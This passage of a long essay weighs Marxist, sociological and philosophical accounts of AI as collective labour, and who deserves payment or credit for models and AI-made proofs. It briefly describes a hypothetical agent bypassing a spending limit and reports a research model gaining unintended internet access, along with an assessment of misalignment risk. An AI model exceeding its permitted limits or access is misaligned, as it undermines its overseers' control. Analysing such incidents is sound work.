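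In his lecture the following year, Pasquinelli nevertheless said there is "a structural isomorphism between labour, automation, and commodity form". He reasons that AI takes in small tasks from people all over the world and produces small tasks in return, so its structure must be the global division of labour. But he doesn't pair the parts of any model with the tasks of any workers, so nobody can check the match, and the claim is a hypothesis by his own standard of 2024.

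Researchers could test whether the organisation of work shapes the machine by comparing two firms that process the same kinds of invoices. At one firm, three clerks specialise in reading, checking and approving invoices, while at the other, each clerk handles an invoice from start to finish. The researchers would train two identical networks, one on each firm's decisions, and examine their internal calculations. If only the first network separates reading, checking and approving, the organisation of work has shaped the machine. If both networks work in the same way, they have learned the task but not how the staff divided it.

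### Combining four theories

In the lecture, Pasquinelli tries to end the dispute by combining labour and value theories with standpoint theories, which stress conflict between social groups, and metric theories, which stress the measurement of work. Each of the four explains something about the cotton mills, and he finds a counterpart to each in AI.

| Theory | In the cotton mills | In AI, according to Pasquinelli |
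|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | Owners moved to the towns after strikes | Microwork |
| Labour | Machines under one roof needed a shared source of motion | Analysis of social patterns |
| Metric | Horsepower compared engines with animals | Psychometrics |
| Value | Owners paid more for power to avoid stoppages | Eigencapital |

The metric theory extends Pasquinelli's account of the perceptron, in which a way of measuring people suggested a new machine. He also cites Moishe Postone, who argued that fourteenth-century Europeans had begun to organise production and trade by more abstract units of time and so needed more exact clocks.

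Combining the theories is sensible because several causes can operate at once and each explains something the others leave out. But a theory with four causes can fit almost any outcome unless it predicts which cause will prevail when they conflict. Pasquinelli writes that employers automate where workers resist most and labour is expensive. Programmers are expensive, but they seldom strike, and many of them see a piece of work through from design to testing. Conflict and a fine division of labour therefore don't explain why AI took over so much programming so early. High pay is a better explanation, which favours the value theory. Another cause, which Pasquinelli doesn't list, is that a computer can run a program and check whether it works.

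### What would eigencapital measure?

Pasquinelli borrows "eigencapital" from the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, who use it for a summary of what data imply about a person's position and worth, like a credit score that covers much more than credit. The name refers to eigenvectors, which statisticians use to reduce many variables to a few. Pasquinelli applies the term to AI models and defines it as the ratio between a model's parameters and "the dimension of the dataset". He regards this ratio as an index of how living labour becomes dead labour, and says it is about calculating relative surplus value.

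It isn't clear whether the dimension of a dataset is the number of examples, the number of variables in each example, or something else. If it is the number of tokens, the language model Chinchilla had a ratio of parameters to tokens less than a sixteenth of Gopher's, yet it was the better model. It had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on over four times as much text. Perhaps a lower ratio means more dead labour for each parameter, but Pasquinelli doesn't specify this. The ratio also doesn't distinguish between text from another model and text from a person.

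More fundamentally, the ratio contains no hours, wages or prices, so it can't show whether workers need less time to cover their wages, which relative surplus value depends on.

To test eigencapital, an economist could record how long translators spend on a contract before and after their agency adopts a model, and what the agency pays them and the model's owner. She could repeat this with several models. If the ratio predicted the hours saved or the owner's profit better than test scores and computing costs did, it would be a useful economic measure. Otherwise it would be only a metaphor, which is how Pasquinelli describes the idea that vectors replace workers.

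### Have knowledge workers become more independent?

Marxists also disagree about how much control employers have over the people who build AI. Post-operaismo, a school that grew out of the Italian Marxism of Alquati's time, holds that "immaterial labour", such as producing knowledge and communication, gives workers a new autonomy. In this view, workers make the machines their own and organise their own cooperation, so employers can no longer direct the work, only take the results.

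Steinhoff (2019), in *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, interviewed workers and managers in the AI industry and concluded that companies still controlled the work, even though AI engineers should be the best example of the autonomy that post-operaismo attributes to immaterial labour. He argued that capital was becoming more autonomous, partly because companies were automating the work of making AI. Google's AutoML, for example, automates some of the work of building models. He writes that post-operaismo "mistakes obsolescence for autonomy". A manager may stop checking a programmer's work because she has won her independence or because she is about to be replaced.

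Interviews in one industry can't show what has happened to knowledge workers in general, and the engineers' high salaries suggest they had some bargaining power. But AI has since taken over much of the coding at leading laboratories, as one would expect if Steinhoff is right.

*Inhuman Power*, a book by Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff published the same year, applies Marx's theory to AI more broadly. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the book, they think AI could become part of the general conditions of production, like the roads and railways that every firm relies on. They call such AI "means of cognition". They expect companies to own machines that perceive and think, whereas post-operaists reserve thinking for people.

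They also ask whether a machine could create value, which Marx thought only human labour could do. Even if a system with general intelligence could do any job, they think it would create value only if it also sold its own capacity to work, for instance because it had to buy its own electricity and computing power. If a company owns a system that answers letters as well as a clerk does, the system is still part of the company's machinery. Whether something is a worker or a machine therefore depends on whether it sells its own capacity to work, as well as on its abilities. Pasquinelli thinks AI will always need workers, but on this theory capitalism could in principle continue without any human ones.

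## Is AI a social technology or an agent with a logic of its own?

Many people who agree with Pasquinelli that AI is a product of society don't find Marx useful. Some compare language models to markets and libraries and conclude, as he does, that it is a mistake to see a model as an independent mind. Other theorists are as critical of technology companies as he is, but think machines have begun to reason in their own way, which a history of labour can't explain.

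### Markets, bureaucracies and libraries

A leading version of the first view is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans published in *Science*. They think large models combine features of two kinds of technology. Cultural technologies, such as writing or library catalogues, let people use what others have found out. Social technologies, such as markets or bureaucracies, let millions of strangers coordinate.

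Markets and bureaucracies work by compressing information. An election turns millions of opinions into a few hundred seats, which is enough to form a government, but nobody can work out each voter's reasons from the result. Farrell and his co-authors call such summaries "lossy", a term for computer files that save space by permanently discarding detail. A language model is a lossy summary of its training texts. Unlike a catalogue, it can also rearrange what it summarises, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language.

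A summary can leave out something very important. Before 2008, central banks judged the financial economy by a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the crisis was building. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to have a similar weakness, with the most accuracy in common situations and the least in rare or new ones. The models might therefore make culture more uniform.

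On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the people who rated the model's answers. In *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi write that a language model creates social relations between its users and the people who wrote its training texts, although the users have the illusion of dealing only with the machine. This is very close to the concealment claim, but they don't trace the illusion to buying and selling. People have long treated nations, bureaucracies and markets as single agents too, because systems of that size are hard to think about clearly.

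Shalizi (2025) calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". That description fits a chatbot's instructions for replacing brake pads, which many people had already written down in some form, but not the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which wasn't in any archive to be retrieved.

### Against the lone mind

Harry Halpin, a philosopher and computer scientist, argues in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence* (2025) that AI researchers started from the wrong picture of the mind. In his view, they adopted Locke and Kant's idea of the independent individual and tried to automate that individual. Even neural network researchers looked for intelligence in the individual, although a large language model is a statistical model of the language people have put on the Web. Halpin's alternative is collective intelligence, in which computers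 connect people's thinking instead of replacing it. He takes the idea from J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, pioneers of interactive computing.

Halpin's main example of the individualist view is Herbert Simon, whose wider programme he describes as an attempt to perfect capitalism. Farrell and Shalizi read Simon in almost the opposite way, admiring him for treating computers, markets and bureaucracies alike as ways for people with limited minds to cope with a complicated world. If one of AI's founders can support both readings, researchers in the field probably never shared a single picture of the mind.

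The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl reject the term "AI" more firmly. In Wired's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (2020), they call it "a perilous belief" that overlooks what people do. They see the programs called AI as a way for people to collaborate through computers. They begin with a common argument that China will win the AI race because AI needs ever more data and the West insists on privacy. The argument looks weaker if the data are contributions from people, because people might contribute more willingly if they had a say in how companies used their work.

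Lanier had made a related point about translation in *The Myth Of AI*. Translation programs rely on the work of human translators, and the profits go to whoever runs the computers, but people say the translators are helping the AI. He compared this to telling labourers that their pyramid serves a god when it really serves an elite.

### What does the division of labour add?

Tarnoff points out that Hayek, a strong opponent of Marxism, could have made Pasquinelli's argument that intelligence is social. Hayek thought of minds and markets as orders that nobody directs. He would have been pleased to learn that the most sophisticated software in history draws on the unplanned activities of a multitude. Farrell and his co-authors use his account of prices to explain what a social technology is. But Hayek concluded that economic planning could never work and Pasquinelli does not, so we can infer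 very little about the politics of AI from the claim that it is social.

Marx distinguished the division of labour in society from the division of labour inside a workshop. In society, one person farms and another makes shoes without anyone assigning them their trades, whereas in a workshop the owner decides who does what. Marx mocked manufacturers who praised planning in their own factories but denounced every attempt to plan the economy.

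Hayek's theory covers only the first kind of division. Most of the forum posts and articles in a training archive were produced roughly this way, since nobody coordinated their writers. The ideal answers and practice tasks belong to the second kind, because a company decided which professionals to hire, how to split up their work, and what to pay for each part. The phrase "division of labour" raises the question of who divides the work and on what terms, which the word "social" doesn't. Pasquinelli gives up much of this advantage when he calls all knowledge a division of labour at large, because Hayek could have said that too.

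Writers outside Marxism also ask about power. Farrell and Shalizi borrow an example from the historian William Cronon. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the grain trade adopted a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect what they bought. Suppose a grade allows up to 2 per cent dirt. A farmer whose grain contains 1 per cent gets the same price as one whose grain contains 2 per cent. The owner of a grain elevator can then mix a bushel of the cleaner grain with a bushel that contains 3 per cent, and sell both at the better grade. The farmers felt cheated, but they found it hard to fight a system that looked purely technical.

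These farmers did not work for the elevator owners, and the dispute was over how a classification treated their products. People whose writing ends up in a training archive are in much the same position, so a theory of wages and workshops explains their situation less well than that of paid annotators.

### Reasoning that nobody wrote

Luciana Parisi, a theorist of digital media, agrees that AI is political but thinks critics have misdescribed it. In *Reprogramming Decisionism* (2017), she writes that these critics treat algorithms either as ideology that designers have built in or as mindless tools for checking data. On both descriptions, a machine can only reproduce what people put into it. Parisi argues that the learning machine "has its own reasoning", because it forms hypotheses when its data are insufficient. Her example is RankBrain, a part of Google's search engine that interprets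 unusual queries. If someone types a long phrase that is new to the program, it has no rule for working out what the person wants and has to guess from how it handled other phrases. In *Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality* (2019), she describes automated procedures as evolving "a new mode of reasoning".

RankBrain is modest evidence for such a large claim, because the program worked out which familiar phrases a new one resembled, and Google had decided in advance what counted as a good result. But Parisi is right that nobody at Google wrote the program's guesses. This matters for systems that target people. She warns that they can combine data of any kind into new ways of classifying someone as a potential enemy, as well as repeat the prejudices in their data. A critic who inspected only the training data would miss these new classifications.

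M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computing, makes the case in more detail in *Beyond Human* (2021). She starts from AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without records of human games, but her simplest example is a handwritten zero. A person recognises it as an upright oval, whereas a neural network receives a grid of numbers for pixel brightness and builds features from them that no programmer would have chosen. Fazi concludes that human and machine abstraction are "incommensurable". She therefore prefers to call AlphaGo Zero's intelligence non-human rather than superhuman, which suggests that it is on the same scale as human intelligence. She also suspects that attempts to explain a network's decisions may fail because there is nothing to translate into human terms.

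The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The side and diagonal of a square have no common measure, meaning that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Mathematicians can still compare them, because the diagonal is √2 (about 1.414) times as long as the side, and this ratio can be calculated to any precision. Fazi accepts that incommensurable things can be compared, but with more difficulty than people assume.

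The evidence suggests that machine and human concepts partly overlap. AlphaGo Zero arrived at many of the corner sequences that people play. Farrell and Shalizi write that researchers can roughly identify some of a language model's internal summaries, but that others may match no human concept.

Fazi has also argued that computation can produce something truly new, a thesis she revisits for generative AI in *Machines That Create* (2024). The proof of October 2026 is better evidence for this thesis than any program available when she wrote. But it poses a problem for the idea of incommensurability, because the model wrote the proof in mathematicians' own language and they can check it line by line.

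Her recent work *The Computational Search for Unity* argues that a language model organises its representations into a reality internal to computation. *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model's output is "not merely derivative of human language", although it recombines existing patterns. She reserves judgement on whether models can grasp meaning.

The media theorist Shane Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, replies that there is only one world, and that people and machines both use language socially within it. He relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that nobody can recognise something as a language without already understanding part of it. The brake pad example supports Denson. If a driver follows the chatbot's six steps and the car stops at the next red light, the steps were about that car, regardless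 of what happened inside the model.

Critics of AI often object to describing it as an alien mind. Pasquinelli and Joler dismiss "alien" minds as part of the myth of autonomy. But Lushetich (2021), in *How many angels can dance on the head of a pin?*, traces the phrase "alien thought" to a 1976 work by another critic, Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of ELIZA.

*The philosophical disability of reason*, a Marxist essay in Radical Philosophy, also replies to Parisi. It compares her position with the claims made for cybernetics in the Soviet Union of the 1960s, when Ilyenkov developed a rival account in which reason arises only in social life. His account has less force against Parisi's example than it would against a machine with no connection to society, because her search engine learned from the queries of millions of people.

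### Does the labour theory settle the politics in advance?

The media theorist Gary Hall wrote his review of *The Eye of the Master*, *30-Second Book Review No.3* (2024), as a prompt for a chatbot to write the book. He instructs the chatbot to "foreclose the question of the politics of artificial intelligence in advance" by relying on the nineteenth-century labour theory of automation. He also instructs it not to consider that intelligent machines might raise radical questions about politics, technology and labour themselves.

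Hall has a point wherever Pasquinelli's theory would fit any outcome, as when Pasquinelli counts every classification as an effect of the division of labour. Someone who holds such a theory can't learn anything from a new machine. But a theory of where machines come from doesn't determine what people should do with them, and the book's own proposals about property and wages are quite open.

Hall also does not name a question that AI has raised and the labour theory rules out. One of the most radical questions AI has raised is whether capitalism could continue without human workers. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff reached that question through Marx, so a Marxist starting point does not have to rule it out. Pasquinelli rules it out himself by insisting that AI will always need workers.

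### Machines their makers don't fully understand

If AI is the new eye of the master, Tarnoff writes, "Not even the master can see inside". He observes that factory owners in Babbage's day gathered their workers in one place, where they could watch the whole process. The developers of a language model know how they trained it, but can't say exactly how it arrives at a particular answer.

Neural networks are harder to follow than Babbage's engines. An engineer could follow every wheel in the working portion of the Difference Engine. In de Prony's workshop, the clerks didn't know what their additions were for, but the mathematicians who planned the work did. Training sets a neural network's weights, so there are no planners who know what each calculation is for.

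AI is hard to understand partly for simpler reasons. Fazi cites the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes three: companies keep their algorithms secret, most people can't read code, and the calculations are too complex for anyone to follow. Only the third is new, since Victorian manufacturers also had trade secrets and few of their customers could have read an engineering drawing.

Even the last cause is partly a matter of choice. Fazi also cites the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 contrasted two ways of working with data. Traditional statisticians look for a simple model that explains how one thing leads to another, while machine learning researchers accept a model they can't interpret if it predicts better. Companies that prefer accuracy to explanation are therefore making a decision that others can hold them responsible for. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2019)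 warns that talk of superhuman systems that nobody can explain gives their makers power without that responsibility.

A thing isn't independent just because people don't understand it. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing that it was alive. An employer can exercise control through a machine he doesn't understand. If a delivery company dismisses the riders its software ranks lowest, they lose their jobs whether or not the manager can explain the ranking. Opacity is therefore a weaker objection to Pasquinelli's view of AI as an instrument of control than Tarnoff suggests, though it counts against the idea that the instrument copies a plan in the master's head.

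### Social origins and agency

People are both social products and agents, though much of this debate assumes that a thing must be one or the other. Fazi remarks that people become speakers by entering a language that already exists. Halpin goes further in a 2022 essay, quoted on organism.earth's page *Harry Halpin*, where he describes the mind as a "historically contingent, collective intelligence". Yet an embezzler who learned her arithmetic at school is still acting on her own plan when she robs her employer.

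Some social technologies also act as agents. An army is made up of people, divides their labour minutely and relies on paperwork, but it can still pursue a campaign and change its plans after a defeat. Its soldiers and officers supply the intelligence, but the example shows that comparing AI to a bureaucracy doesn't prove that AI can't pursue a goal.

Farrell and his co-authors say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their ideas of it as evidence comes in, and invent new goals. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do the same, but in March 2025 they judged that existing systems were all very far from doing so, and thought that more data and computing power would not turn large models into agents.

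By late 2026 many systems built on large models passed part of this test. For example, a programming agent runs its code, reads the error message, works out which of its assumptions was wrong and tries something else. It acts on a computer system that changes in response, and it revises its view of that system. There is much less evidence that such agents invent goals beyond the smaller steps they need for a task. The description of large models as something like library catalogues no longer fits well, but they still draw on what other people know.

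### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Suppose an accounts office gives an AI agent a backlog of invoices on Friday evening. If the agent finishes by Monday without being told what to do at each stage, it has worked independently of step-by-step instruction. If it has also bypassed the office's spending limit because that was quicker, it has acted independently of the people who made it and put it to work. It would still not be independent of society, because it learned to read from people's writing, runs on electricity that people supply, and would have no invoices to process if firms didn't trade with one another.

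AI agents in 2026 often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is good evidence that they can work without step-by-step instruction. It also shows that Pasquinelli and Joler's 2020 description of machines that "constantly call for human help" no longer holds, at least for this kind of work. But people chose the tasks and could have stopped the agents at any time, so the length of the tasks doesn't show that the agents have escaped human control.

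OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the incident in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. The incident shows a gap in the developers' control, but it doesn't show that the model had a purpose of its own, and OpenAI was still able to stop the work.

In October METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or the way Anthropic had trained them. It judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. It therefore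 remains uncertain how far current models share their developers' aims, and the main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable.

None of this evidence shows that AI is independent of society. In that sense, Pasquinelli is right that automation is never autonomous. But he also dismisses the idea that AI may become autonomous as "pure fantasy". This doesn't answer worries about control, though readers who know how engineers use the word "autonomous" will take it that way. A model could learn everything from people and still use what it learned in ways that its makers neither intended nor could prevent.

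## Who has a claim on AI if it is built from collective work?

If a model learned its skills from the work of millions of people, it may seem obvious that they have a claim on it. But the argument for the entitlement claim has several steps:

1. Companies make AI from the work of a very large number of people.
2. They neither paid most of these people for this use nor asked their permission.
3. People whose work goes into a valuable product without payment or permission have a claim on that product.
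4. Therefore, the people whose work went into AI have a claim on it.

Research on training data can show where the work came from and who got paid for it, but it can't establish the third statement, which is a moral premise and has exceptions. If volunteers plant flowers in a park, the café next door may get more customers, but few people would say that the volunteers own part of the café. It would be different if the café's owner picked the flowers and sold them. Training a model falls between these cases, because the company copies what people wrote but leaves the original in place. Contributors therefore need a complaint other than losing their work, and what they can claim depends on which complaint they make.

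| Basis of the claim | Who has it | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Everyone whose work went into the model | Payment or credit in proportion |
| Consent | People who would have refused or set conditions | Permission in advance, or removal |
| Harm | People whose work AI replaces, even if they contributed nothing | Compensation |
| Membership of society | Everyone, including people who have never been online | An equal share, or a vote |

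Pasquinelli's history emphasises contribution, but a Marxist can't assume that contributing to AI gives people a claim on it. In 1875 Marx criticised German socialists for demanding that workers receive the full proceeds of their labour. He replied that some of the proceeds had to pay for new machines, schools and support for people unable to work. He also thought that pay in proportion to work favoured the strong over the weak and people without children over those with families.

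### Paying people for data

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and others, argues that technology companies treat data as a free by-product of people's leisure, and that paying for data as work would give people a reason to supply better data. Lanier and Weyl call their broader ideal "data dignity". Because one person's data are worth little to a large company, they want organisations similar to trade unions to negotiate for many people at once.

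The sums would be small at present. OpenAI's revenue in 2025, its last full year, was about $13 billion, and the International Telecommunication Union estimates that 6 billion people use the internet. If OpenAI divided a tenth of its revenue equally among them, each would receive

$13 billion × 0.1 ÷ 6 billion ≈ $0.22

for the year. Even the entire revenue would come to only $2.17 each. If AI companies together took in $10 trillion a year, a little under a tenth of the present world economy, the same share would be worth $167. That would matter a great deal to the poorest recipients, so the case for such a payment depends heavily on how large the industry becomes.

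### Settlements and licences

Copyright already gives some contributors a legal claim. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered about 500,000 books at roughly $3,000 each before lawyers' fees, or 3.75 cents a word for an 80,000-word book. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words. At the same rate, those words would cost just over $1 trillion, nearly 80 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

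The settlement didn't establish that authors are owed anything for what a model learns from their work. Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had also bought and scanned many printed books, and their authors had no claim under the settlement unless Anthropic had pirated their books too.

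Licences are also a poor way to pay the people who did the work. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. The money went to Reddit, not to the users who wrote the posts. Someone who explained on a forum in 2009 how to replace brake pads would likewise go unpaid if the forum's owner sold the archive.

### Public ownership

In the chapter that e-flux republished, Pasquinelli mentions two proposals for dealing with the data monopolies. The literary critic Fredric Jameson suggested turning them into public services, and Nick Srnicek, who writes about the digital economy, favours building public alternatives.

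Public ownership avoids having to measure what each person contributed. Alaska, for instance, invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025, whether or not they had ever worked in the oil industry. But Alaska's oil comes from the state that shares the revenue, whereas the writing that AI companies use comes from all over the world. If the American government took over OpenAI, Americans who had never written anything online would become part-owners, while the workers in Kenya who helped to make ChatGPT safer would not.

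A change of owner might also leave the technology's uses unchanged. A public delivery service could use the same software as a private one to rank its riders and dismiss those at the bottom.

### Bargaining by data workers

Data workers, unlike the writers of old forum posts, can still withhold their work. Mercor's 30,000 contractors together earn more than $4 million a day, so a 10 per cent rise would give each of them about $13 more a day on average. If an amount equal to a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 revenue were shared equally among all internet users each year, each user would receive less than that in sixty years.

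To bargain, though, these workers have to find one another, which is difficult when they work alone in different countries. Lilly Irani helped create Turkopticon, where workers on Mechanical Turk could review the customers who gave them tasks. In 2023, more than 150 data workers and content moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union. Companies can move this work to another country, so a union in one city may win little by itself.

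Hollywood's screenwriters had more success. They went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from treating AI as a writer. The studios already owned thousands of old scripts, but they needed new ones.

### Pasquinelli's programme and AI abolitionism

Pasquinelli thinks critics should begin by taking the AI monopolies apart "step by step, file by file, dataset by dataset". He calls this "deconnectionism", a pun on the connectionist approach to AI. It mostly means research that exposes where a system came from, such as Adam Harvey's work on face recognition datasets. But withdrawing a dataset, as Stanford and others did after that work, doesn't change the models that companies have already trained on it. Regulators can go further, as in 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete the face recognition models it had built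 with its users' pictures.

Pasquinelli wants a much larger change. He writes that before people can build truly new technologies, they must transform or abolish the wage system and property rights on which complex machines rest. He calls this first step "not technological but political". He considers ethical rules for AI insufficient because they don't address the political purpose of automation.

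This order makes sense if the labour theory of automation is right, because a machine that copies an unequal division of labour will preserve the inequality whoever owns it. But there is little evidence that the architecture of neural networks copies any division of labour. The training examples matter more, and people can change those without first abolishing wages. Pasquinelli also does not indicate what contributors should receive in the meantime.

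Abolitionists want to resist AI rather than reform it. Claudia Aradau and Mercedes Bunz discuss their position in *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, an essay in Radical Philosophy. They describe a professor whose head kept vanishing when he used a virtual background on Zoom, because he wasn't white and the software didn't recognise his face. Developers could correct this with more varied training pictures, but better recognition of dark-skinned faces also makes it easier for the police to track dark-skinned people. Paying the public a dividend from AI would not solve this either, because it would give people a financial interest in more surveillance.

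Some technology workers have taken a similar view of particular projects. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against a contract to automate the analysis of drone videos for the American military, and Google decided not to renew it.

Aradau and Bunz stop short of abolitionism because of VFRAME, a project that Harvey founded. It helps human rights researchers who have thousands of hours of video from the war in Syria and can't watch it all. Harvey's group trained a model to find cluster munitions, which many countries have banned. Friends and collaborators drew boxes around the weapons in real footage. Because clear images of the weapons are rare, the group also used 3D models to produce thousands more.

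Aradau and Bunz conclude that "another AI" is possible. VFRAME shows that activists can use computer vision methods for their own purposes, which counts against abolishing AI as a whole. But an abolitionist could accept VFRAME and still want to ban face recognition by the police. The project is also tiny, so it doesn't show that a group of friends could build an alternative to a leading language model.

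### Who gets credit for a proof?

In mathematics, contributors usually want credit more than money. Nobody can own a theorem, but mathematicians' careers depend on having their names on their results. Abrishami reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of new papers acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. About 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution.

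When OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, its paper listed only "OpenAI" as author. In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compared this to the Higgs boson paper by the "ATLAS Collaboration". But that paper names nearly three thousand people at the end, and Fortnow thought OpenAI should also list everyone who worked on the model if it published its paper. Anthropic soon announced a disproof of its own, with its model Claude as the author.

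Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and colleagues opposed such practices in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2 June 2026). They want credit and responsibility to remain with people. They write that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result", which is very close to the concealment claim. They also ask that nobody use mathematicians' work as training data without consent, and they call for public computing facilities. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, whose *Signatories* page lists 4,440 names.

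That summer, OpenAI argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. The company took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but attributed the arguments to its system.

Michael Harris, a mathematician who helped write the declaration, regards human authorship as a political principle, not something that follows from the concept of an author. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, he quotes another of the declaration's drafters, who complained that OpenAI was taking "all responsibility and no credit". Harris also points to the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher, which require every author to be an identifiable human being and don't allow collective authorship, so neither "OpenAI" nor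 "Claude" would qualify.

This argument is partly about what an author's name is for. The name shows who will answer for mistakes, which a company can do and Claude can't. It also gives credit for the ideas, and OpenAI is right that someone who only typed "keep going" did not devise the proof, though the system didn't devise all of it either.

According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, one of the ten results, a better limit on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of many dimensions, depended on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016. Miller accused OpenAI of misconduct for presenting the argument as its own. Another result, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a specialist in the subject, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had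 tried to give proper credit, and he blamed the company's publicity department. OpenAI corrected its announcement and promised to update the paper.

Anthropic was more careful in August, when Claude made progress towards proving the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 per cent of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic called the result "Claude's paper" but named the mathematicians whose work Claude had combined, and the mathematician James Maynard praised this presentation in Scientific American. The credit took another form in November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found the proof of the full hypothesis "working with Claude" (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

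On a division-of-labour view, all these bylines leave out most of the people involved. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture also depended on the people who posed the problem, proved related results and wrote Mathlib, and on the many authors from whose papers the model learned how mathematicians argue. Proofs by people also depend on the work of others, so a defender of this view should admit that human bylines have always been incomplete too.

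It doesn't follow that all these people are authors. Fortnow wouldn't list the mathematicians whose work is in the training data even if he could, because researchers cite the work they rely on rather than list its authors as their own co-authors. Someone who takes a division-of-labour view could accept this and still ask for credits like a film's, which name hundreds of people by their jobs without treating them all as directors. For a proof, the credits could say who posed the problem, which earlier papers supplied the main steps, which model combined them and who checked the result.

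Citations have an advantage over money, because naming Miller takes nothing from anyone else. But they work only for ideas that somebody can trace. If a model picked up a technique from two hundred papers, thanking all mathematicians would not help any of their authors get a job. Tracing ideas also takes work. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a project announced by Terence Tao that invites mathematicians, possibly including some who should have been cited, to repair the incomplete citations in OpenAI's October papers.

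Others draw the opposite conclusion from the collective nature of mathematics. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, describes the body of proven truths as a product of humanity, and suggests that faster progress may require giving up individual credit. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. This is a good argument for publishing proofs however they were found, but a poor one for letting a company keep sole control of a model built from that common work, since the model isn't public.

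Mathematicians had more influence over work that had not yet been done. Students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon" in which teams would use AI to try to solve open problems, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic and a matching pledge from OpenAI. Several thousand people signed a letter against it, partly because they feared that AI companies would take credit for the students' efforts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the organisers and their critics agreed to look for clearer proofs of old results instead. Anthropic and OpenAI dropped out, and a non-profit and a trading firm took their place.

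### Three objections

Every invention draws on inherited knowledge, which suggests that AI companies owe nothing special for doing so. Babbage's engine used a method that Henry Briggs had partly anticipated two centuries earlier, but nobody thinks Babbage should have paid Briggs's heirs. A critic can reply that Briggs's method remained free for everyone, while the leading AI companies keep their models' parameters secret. This reply doesn't apply to companies that publish their models for anyone to download.

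In a 2000 essay for Boston Review, Herbert Simon guessed that shared knowledge and institutions produce at least 90 per cent of income in rich countries. He thought this could morally justify a 90 per cent income tax, although he proposed 70 per cent. Nobody can verify such an estimate. His reasoning also applies to a plumber as much as to OpenAI, so it supports taxing everyone rather than a special claim on AI.

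A different objection is that each contribution is too small to count. Suppose a model works if it has learned from at least 900 of 1,000 forum writers. Removing any one of them makes no difference, so each seems to have contributed nothing, yet without them there would be no model. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide credit in such cases. In his method, the writers join one at a time in random order, and the model starts to work when the 900th arrives. Each writer is equally likely to be the 900th, so each deserves a thousandth of the credit.

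A small share therefore still counts, but it may not be worth paying out, since sending somebody 22 cents could cost more than 22 cents. But a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, kept in one fund, would be $1.3 billion, enough to pay for a good deal of public computing. This favours collective remedies over individual payments.

Finally, companies can say that the public already gets its share by using AI. Many people use chatbots for free, and one useful explanation of a medical letter is worth far more to a patient than 22 cents. OpenAI also offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. This is a convincing objection to small cash payments, but it is less convincing in the case of a translator who lost her customers to a program she can now use for free. Free use also doesn't give anyone a say in what the company builds, whom it credits or how long the service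 stays free.
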